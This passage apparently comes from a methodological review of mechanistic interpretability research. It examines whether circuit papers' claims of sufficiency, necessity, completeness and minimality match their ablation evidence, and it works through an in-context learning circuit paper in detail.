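Khan and colleagues scored the labels and the task description. The table shows results for the four language models they ran inside HyVE.

| Model | Right category of role | Quality of role description | Right description of task |
|---|---|---|---|
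| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The benchmark supplies the circuit, so these numbers don't measure whether the circuit is sufficient, necessary, complete or minimal. Even a perfect task description would be weak evidence about the mechanism, because the agent also sees examples of the model's inputs and outputs and might guess the task from those. The stronger models usually proposed reasonable roles. Their failures came more often from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run and unresolved hypotheses. A fluent summary from such an agent may therefore contain labels that the agent has not properly tested.

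### How often wording outruns evidence

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often interpretability papers claim more than their methods support. They used the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs:

1. Association: do A and B occur together?
2. Intervention: does changing A change B?
3. Counterfactual: in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been?

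The pilot study covers 186 claims from 50 papers. Each claim is assigned two rungs, one for the method behind it and one for its wording, and there is a gap if the wording is on the higher rung. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main annotation under human supervision, using a codebook to extract the claims and assign the rungs.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with wording one rung too high in 76 and two rungs too high in 23. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

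Joshi and colleagues also had 43 of the claims checked against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction. This is reassuring about the extraction but less so about the main result. Most of the corrections concerned where in the paper a claim appeared, and two concerned the method. The strength of the wording is harder to judge, and the annotators often disagreed about it. When seven language models rated the same claims, they agreed unanimously on the wording's rung for only 34.4% of them, and their overall agreement fell short of the threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

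The headline figure is uncertain. It falls to 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as claims of uniqueness. In a rerun with a fixed prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9% of claims. Hedging didn't change a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers could interpret the wording, and warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

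The ladder classifies evidence, while the four claims concern different properties of a circuit. The tests for all four claims use ablation, which the codebook puts on the second rung. The two schemes can therefore differ in either direction.

- A researcher runs a removal test and calls the circuit necessary. The codebook counts this as a gap, because it puts "necessary" on the third rung, but the removal test is the right one for joint necessity.
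- A researcher runs only a keep-only test and writes that ablating the circuit degrades performance. The method and the wording are both on the second rung, so there is no gap, but the researcher has run the wrong test.

The codebook also gives "These heads perform the IOI task" as an example of third-rung wording. By the wording table above, that sentence is a sufficiency claim, which a keep-only test can support. If such sentences were read as sufficiency claims, some of the 99 gaps would probably disappear, and mismatches that the ladder can't detect would replace them.

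Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist for authors to report the quantity measured, the rungs of method and claim, the alternatives not ruled out, the robustness checks and the range of application. The checklist is not always consistent with their codebook. It classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, while the codebook puts "encodes" on the third rung. An author who has only shown that information about Y is readable from X would therefore pass the checklist but have a two-rung gap under the codebook.

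### An audit of stated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, ask whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports a causal claim. They list three such assumptions for activation patching: the circuit includes every causal pathway, patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the score reflects the behaviour of interest.

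Lin and Liu audited ten papers, and none has a section for such assumptions. Six discuss them in part and four don't state them at all. Five papers present a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions, and three more do so partly. Lin and Liu sum this up as "Validation is not identification". A high score shows what happened after an intervention, but a further argument is needed to show that the result singles out one mechanism.

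One person coded the ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately rather than at random, so the counts can't be generalised to the field. Two coders extended the analysis to 30 papers and again found no section dedicated to assumptions. But they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would hardly be visible, so this second result adds little evidence.

The audit is also wrong that Wang and colleagues patched ten heads in the IOI paper and never considered parallel pathways. Their circuit has 26 heads, they devote a section to the backup name movers, and they introduce their completeness criterion with an example of two parallel circuits.

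That example also shows how the audit differs from the four claims. Lin and Liu's first assumption is a completeness claim, their second concerns backups, and researchers can test both. Researchers who report incompleteness scores have examined these assumptions even if their paper has no section named for them. A paper could also list every assumption and still describe a circuit that fails all four tests. For readers of circuit papers, the most useful part of the proposal is the request that researchers test each core assumption or say what finding would count against it.

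### A paper that disclaims minimality

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small particle-physics transformer that distinguishes jets (sprays of particles) produced by top quarks from those produced by lighter quarks and gluons. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the full model scores 0.979.

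With all but six of its sixteen attention heads masked, the model has an AUC of 0.953, which is 97.3% of the full model's. Rai and Ganguly present this as a test of sufficiency. They write, "We do not do such a minimality test in this work."

They say that their circuit outperforms typical sets of six heads "while not being uniquely so". Of 200 random sets of that size, eight did at least as well. They add that 200 is a small sample of the 8,008 possible sets. If the same share held for all of them, about 320 sets would do at least as well as the circuit.

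A percentage of the full AUC overstates how much a circuit recovers, because guessing already achieves about half of the full AUC. Measured from 0.5, the six heads recover 94% of the model's advantage over guessing. The correction matters more for the paper's claim that a single head is sufficient to recover 88.6% of the AUC, because that figure falls to 77%, which a random set of six heads matches on average.

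Even an AUC of 0.5 may be too low a baseline. A simple classifier trained on the model's particle embeddings, before any attention layer, reached 0.918, so the model might do much better than guessing with all sixteen heads masked. Mahdavi and colleagues ask for an empty-circuit baseline, which here would be the model's score with all heads masked. Rai and Ganguly's sequence of sufficiency tests starts with one head active, so it doesn't include that score.

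The careful wording is in the results section. The abstract opens by saying that mechanistic interpretability works by "identifying the minimal subset of internal components". This describes the aim of the field, not the six heads, but someone who read only the abstract could easily think the circuit had been shown to be minimal, the one property that Rai and Ganguly say they didn't test.

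## A worked reading of one circuit paper

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a circuit for one simple form of it. Gao and Gao address whether the circuit is sufficient, necessary, complete and minimal, and they publish enough numbers for a reader to check most of their claims.

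### The task and the circuit

The paper's prompts list up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label. Sentences about food might be labeled "foo" and film reviews "bar". The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model should supply the label for that sentence's class. The labels are arbitrary, so the model can't know them from training.

Gao and Gao score each model by its margin, which is the logit of the right label minus the logit of the other label. They measure the margin in nats, and a margin of 1 nat means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the right label. They study Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Unless another model is named, the numbers below are for Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads.

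In the paper's account, each label token stores the label itself and the class of the sentence before it. At the final arrow, the model classifies the new sentence, finds the labels stored with that class and copies them to the output. It does this only if some label has occurred more than once. Otherwise the heads attend to the start of the prompt and copy nothing.

| Heads | Where they act | Proposed role |
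|---|---|---|
| Writers | label tokens, middle layers | store the class of the preceding sentence |
| Duplicate-token heads (16) | label tokens, layers 1–9 | detect that a label has occurred before |
| Pooling heads | final arrow, layers 20–23 | bring the repeat signal to the arrow |
| Query heads (2) | final arrow, layers 22–23 | write the class of the new sentence |
| Readers (about 90, of which 20 feature in most tests) | final arrow, upper layers | attend to the labels with the matching class |
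| Copiers | final arrow, layers 30–35 | write the collected label to the output |
| Brakes (24) | final arrow, layers 22–34 | lower the score of the most recent label |

### Keeping only the named heads

According to the abstract, "the named heads alone reproduce the behaviour". This is a sufficiency claim, and the evidence for it is a keep-only test. Gao and Gao keep 67 named heads and the late MLPs, and replace every other head's output with its output on another prompt that uses the same two labels. They then add 12 heads that they found by ablating heads one at a time, for a total of 79 heads.

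Gao and Gao make these replacements only at the final arrow. Every head keeps running at all the other tokens, including the label tokens, where the writers and duplicate-token heads act. Keeping those heads at the arrow therefore doesn't test their proposed roles, and any unnamed head that contributes at the label tokens still does so. Gao and Gao acknowledge that the test covers only the readout, given intact label tokens. The early MLPs apparently keep running at the arrow too. In a separate test with symbol labels, removing the MLPs outside the named late ones worsened performance by 1.1 nats.

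The table gives the margins for two kinds of label, symbols such as "foo" and rare words such as "zorp". These margins follow from the differences that Gao and Gao report. The gap is the circuit's distance from the intact model, |F(M) − F(C)|.

| Heads kept at the arrow | Margin, symbols | Gap | Margin, rare words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all (intact model) | 0.55 | 0 | 1.14 | 0 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
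| random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 0.89 | 2.40 | 1.26 |
| random set of 189 | −0.09 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| none | −0.14 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

The margin is close to zero when no heads are kept, because information from this prompt's examples can't reach the arrow without attention.

Gao and Gao say the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin on both kinds of label. The simple ratio F(C)/F(M) is 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words. Normalised faithfulness, which subtracts the score with no heads, is 59% for symbols and 51% for rare words. "About 60%" is therefore slightly high, and by either measure the 79 heads are sufficient only by a loose standard.

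The set of 189 heads comes from a later study of labels that are ordinary words, such as "animal", which added 110 heads. When the labels are symbols, the intact model favours the right label by about 1.7 to 1, and the 189 heads alone favour it by about 4.2 to 1. Gao and Gao correctly present this as the circuit doing better than the model, but the gap between the circuit and the model is larger than the gap with no heads at all. The 110 extra heads made the circuit less faithful by the measure that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit.

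*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, explains how both can be true. Papers use "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs, where higher is better, and for how far its behavior is from the model's, where zero is best. *MIB* scores the two separately, and distance is the recommended measure for explaining the model's full algorithm. The 189 heads score very well on performance and badly on distance.

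The overshoot probably comes from how Gao and Gao chose the heads. They chose at least 73 of the 110 because removing them lowered the margin. Selecting heads this way favors those that raise the margin and leaves out many that lower it, so the finished circuit has too few heads holding the margin down.

The match is much better on ordinary words. For these, Gao and Gao run each prompt with the two labels in both arrangements to isolate the part of the margin that follows the examples rather than the meaning of the label. This part is 2.87 nats in the intact model. The 189 heads alone come within 0.16 nats of it, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. This is their best evidence of sufficiency in the strict sense. In Llama, a circuit of 163 heads also comes within 0.03 nats of the intact model on symbols, but it overshoots by 0.75 nats on rare words.

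All these figures are averages. Reordering the examples leaves the intact model's average margin unchanged but moves the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. A circuit could match the average and still respond to the order quite differently from the intact model, and the brakes are supposed to control that response.

Gao and Gao make another sufficiency claim about a small transformer whose weights they set by hand. The transformer has the parts they describe and the same reading and gating behaviour. This shows that the design can work but, as they point out, not that a trained model would use it.

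### Random sets and replacement values

Random sets of heads from the same layers do about as badly as keeping no heads, so the result is specific to the named heads. But random sets are an easy baseline to beat, because the task needs several kinds of head in sequence and a random set is unlikely to include enough of each. Gao and Gao also give a single figure for each random control, whereas Makou and colleagues showed how much random sets vary by comparing each of their copying circuits with 100 random sets of the same size.

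The replacement value matters more. Gao and Gao first used each head's average output on ordinary text. The margin then fell to between −0.79 and −0.88, whether they kept the named heads, a random set or nothing. These averages differed so much from the heads' usual output on the task that the later layers stopped working properly, and the test could no longer be used to distinguish a good set from a bad one.

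They then took the replacement from the next prompt in their data. This was a mistake because that prompt contained the same sentences with a different pair of symbols, so the ablated heads still received the right classes. The 79 heads scored 0.49 above the intact model on symbols with this replacement, but 0.28 below it with a properly matched prompt. In the word-label data, the next prompt had the two labels swapped, so the same procedure fed in the wrong answer.

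Gao and Gao disclose the error and say that every comparison between the circuit and the intact model now uses the matched replacement. One appendix still reports that a set of 91 heads scored 0.46 above the intact model on symbols, which looks like a result from the old procedure.

### "The circuit is complete"

Gao and Gao write, "Within the layers where the mechanism lives, then, the circuit is complete." They base this claim on the keep-only test with 189 heads and on a test that removes the unnamed heads from one range of layers at a time.

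| Unnamed heads removed from | Change in margin, symbols | Change in margin, rare words |
|---|---|---|
| layers 0–19 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| layers 20–27 | +0.40 | +0.99 |
| layers 28–35 | +0.35 | +0.65 |

The paper treats a range of layers as finished if removing its unnamed heads doesn't lower the margin. This is a reasonable check for missing heads that help produce the answer, and passing it supports sufficiency. But a complete circuit also includes the heads that suppress the answer. Removing the unnamed heads of layers 20–27 raises the margin by 0.40, from 0.55 to 0.95, so those heads affect the answer and the table is evidence against completeness.

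Neither test ablates any of the named heads, so the set K in Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion is empty in both, and the incompleteness score is the gap of 0.89 or 1.26. The circuit fails the criterion with K empty, without a search for a more difficult K.

There are also signs that a difficult K exists. Before adding any of the unnamed heads in layers 22 and 23 to the circuit, Gao and Gao tested the effect of removing them. Removing them all together raised the loss on rare words by 0.36 nats, while the changes from removing each head separately summed to −0.01. Some heads hindered the model only when the others were present. Tests that keep every named head in place can miss such interactions.

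One experiment goes beyond the keep-only test. Gao and Gao took the 189 heads identified in the base model and removed them from Qwen3-4B instruct, the version further trained to follow instructions. Performance fell by 0.61 nats on symbols and 1.00 on rare words, compared with 0.60 and 1.00 when they removed every head. The other 963 heads could not recover the answer, which is good evidence of joint necessity. Makou and colleagues call this test "necessity (completeness)", so some readers would accept it as support for the word "complete".

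It doesn't rule out a missing backup, though, since a backup reader outside the set might depend on the two query heads inside it. Gao and Gao removed all 189 heads together only in the instruct model, so joint necessity remains untested in the three base models that the paper is mainly about.

### Completeness on new prompts

Gao and Gao also use "completeness" to describe whether a set of heads still works on prompts they did not use to select it. They chose the heads using one sample of prompts and ablated them on another.

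| Set removed | Change in margin | Random set of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers, Qwen | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| 24 brakes, Qwen | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| 20 readers, Llama | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes, Llama | +1.90 | +0.12 |

This check is useful because a new sample exposes heads that seemed important only by chance in the first one. But it tests only the heads already on the list, so it can't find missing ones. It shows that the readers are partially necessary, since removing them does more damage than removing random heads, and that the brakes suppress the answer.

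The new prompts come from the same pools of sentences as the old ones, so they test whether the result depended on the particular sample more than whether it holds for new kinds of input. The experiments on topics, languages and sentiment are better evidence that the circuit generalizes. With symbol labels on those prompts, the circuit came within 0.05 nats of the intact model in Qwen, but fell short by 0.58 nats in Llama and 0.82 in SmolLM3.

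### Populations instead of a minimal set

Gao and Gao claim less about minimality than most circuit papers do. They report that "No single reader or brake is necessary in the intact network" and say they haven't run Wang and colleagues' test, which ablates each head after removing others. They describe the readers and brakes as populations, large groups of heads that do the same job together.

The evidence for populations is strong. In Llama, removing any one of the 288 heads in layers 16–27 changes the margin by at most 0.12 nats, and for 271 of them the change is at most 0.03 nats. But removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raises the margin by 1.90 nats.

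"No single reader is necessary" is true only if "necessary" means that the behaviour collapses without it. On the prompts with natural topics, the most important reader in Qwen3-4B accounts for 18% of the margin, so that head is individually necessary if any clear damage counts. Single ablations can also understate what a head does. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, other components in the study of the Hydra effect compensated for about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed. At that rate, a head whose removal has an effect of 0.09 nats could be contributing 0.30 nats.

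Gao and Gao explain the populations by the limited output of each head. No head writes more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. The arithmetic is right, but it explains less than they suggest:

- They also give the margin on twelve-example prompts as 0.68 nats, for which four heads would be enough.
- The limit applies to heads that write directly to the output, which are mostly the copiers. Attention in the readers' layers directly contributes only 0.14 of the 0.68 nats, so the limit can't explain why there are about 90 readers.
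- A head could write nothing to the output and still be necessary, because later heads depend on it.

Gao and Gao tested whether output strength was the only constraint by removing seventeen reader heads and amplifying the remaining three. If it were, the stronger three should make up for the missing seventeen. On rare words, removing the seventeen raised the loss by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the remaining three reduced that increase only to 0.46 nats. They conclude that the removed heads carry information that the other three lack, but leave open why training spread the work across so many heads.

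The circuit of 189 heads may well include some it doesn't need. Most of the 110 heads added late barely matter individually on symbol prompts, although together they raise the circuit's margin on those prompts by 1.17 nats. Without further removals, nobody can say how many of the 110 the circuit needs.

### "Necessary and sufficient"

In a summary table, Gao and Gao label some steps "named", which they define to mean that "a small set of heads is necessary and sufficient". In Qwen, they apply the label to the query heads and the duplicate-token heads.

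To test the two query heads, the researchers changed the class of the final sentence and copied the heads' outputs from the changed prompt into the original run. This moved the margin by 0.53 nats, or 40% of the 1.33 that the full change produced, while random pairs moved it by less than 0.05. Removing the heads one at a time reduced the margin by 0.14 and 0.12 nats. The pair is therefore sufficient to shift the answer partway, but the evidence that it is necessary is modest.

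Gao and Gao also copied activations from prompts with a different sentence of the same class, and the answer moved by at most 0.06 nats. The effect therefore depends on the class and isn't just a disturbance from inserting another prompt's activations. They credit this kind of control to Quirke's *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026). Quirke asked whether a head's activation can carry a requested computation into a different prompt, and none of the heads tested in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did so cleanly. Gao and Gao pair nearly identical prompts, so their result supports the label "query head" only for prompts of this kind.

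The duplicate-token heads contribute to the repeat signal but fall further short of sufficiency. The signal is a single direction in the residual stream, with a value of about +18 when labels repeat and −21 when they don't. Ablating the sixteen heads moved it from +18.3 to −0.3, about halfway to the no-repeat value, and Gao and Gao say they don't know where the rest comes from. Elsewhere in the paper, what they call the same ablation lowers the signal only to +13 and worsens performance by 0.28 nats. Gao and Gao consider the effect of these heads on the answer established only in Qwen.

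The abstract also states that "no label is favored" without the repeat signal. This is nearly true of Qwen, which gives a label on only 10% of prompts where no label repeats, but Llama gives one on 67% of them. Subtracting the signal from prompts with repeated labels lowers Qwen's margin by 0.72 nats, so "strengthens the readout" describes the results better than "gates".

### The claim about stored labels

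The account of the label tokens depends on a different kind of experiment, which can be misleading. Gao and Gao took two prompts that differed only in their labels and copied the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer from one prompt to the other. (Keys determine where later heads attend, and values determine what they copy.) The answer moved by 7.18 nats, exactly as much as when the labels themselves change.

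This apparently perfect sufficiency was guaranteed, because all the information later tokens receive from a label token passes through those keys and values. Copying them all is therefore equivalent to changing the label. A reviewer pointed out that the same result holds in a transformer with random weights, and Gao and Gao include the proof.

The paper's narrower experiments could have failed. Exchanging the sentences between classes while leaving the labels alone lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Copying only the label tokens' keys and values in layers 21–29 reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. For eight readers, copying the keys alone lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while copying the values alone raised it by 0.10. When the labels changed instead, the values had the larger effect. This is good evidence that the keys carry the class and the values carry the label, but it doesn't show which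 heads put that information there.

### The story rewritten

With each sentence limited to what its experiment supports, the paper's account of Qwen3-4B would read roughly as follows.

Label tokens carry the class of the preceding sentence in their keys and the label in their values, and changing either one changes the answer. When the label tokens are intact, 189 of the 1,152 heads, acting at the final arrow, are enough to favour the right label. With arbitrary labels, they favour it more strongly than the whole model does. Two query heads carry about 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class. Twenty reader heads matter much more than random heads, while 24 brake heads lower the margin. Some heads outside the 189 also lower it. A signal that some label has repeated strengthens the readout, and sixteen duplicate-token heads supply part of that signal. Removing the 189 heads from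 the instruct model makes it lose the answer.

The stronger claims remain open until someone runs further experiments.

| Open claim | Missing experiment |
|---|---|
| The named heads are sufficient for the whole task, from examples to answer. | Ablate the unnamed heads at every token, including the label tokens. |
| The circuit behaves like the model. | Compare the two prompt by prompt, including after reordering the examples. |
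| The base model needs the 189 heads. | Remove them from the base model, and compare with removing random sets of 189. |
| The circuit is complete. | Add the missing brakes, then ablate the same sets K in circuit and model, starting with the twenty readers. |
| The circuit is minimal. | Ablate each head after removing others of its class, then try removing whole groups. |
| The two query heads are necessary and sufficient for their step. | Ablate both at once, then keep them while ablating every other head that could supply the sentence's class. |
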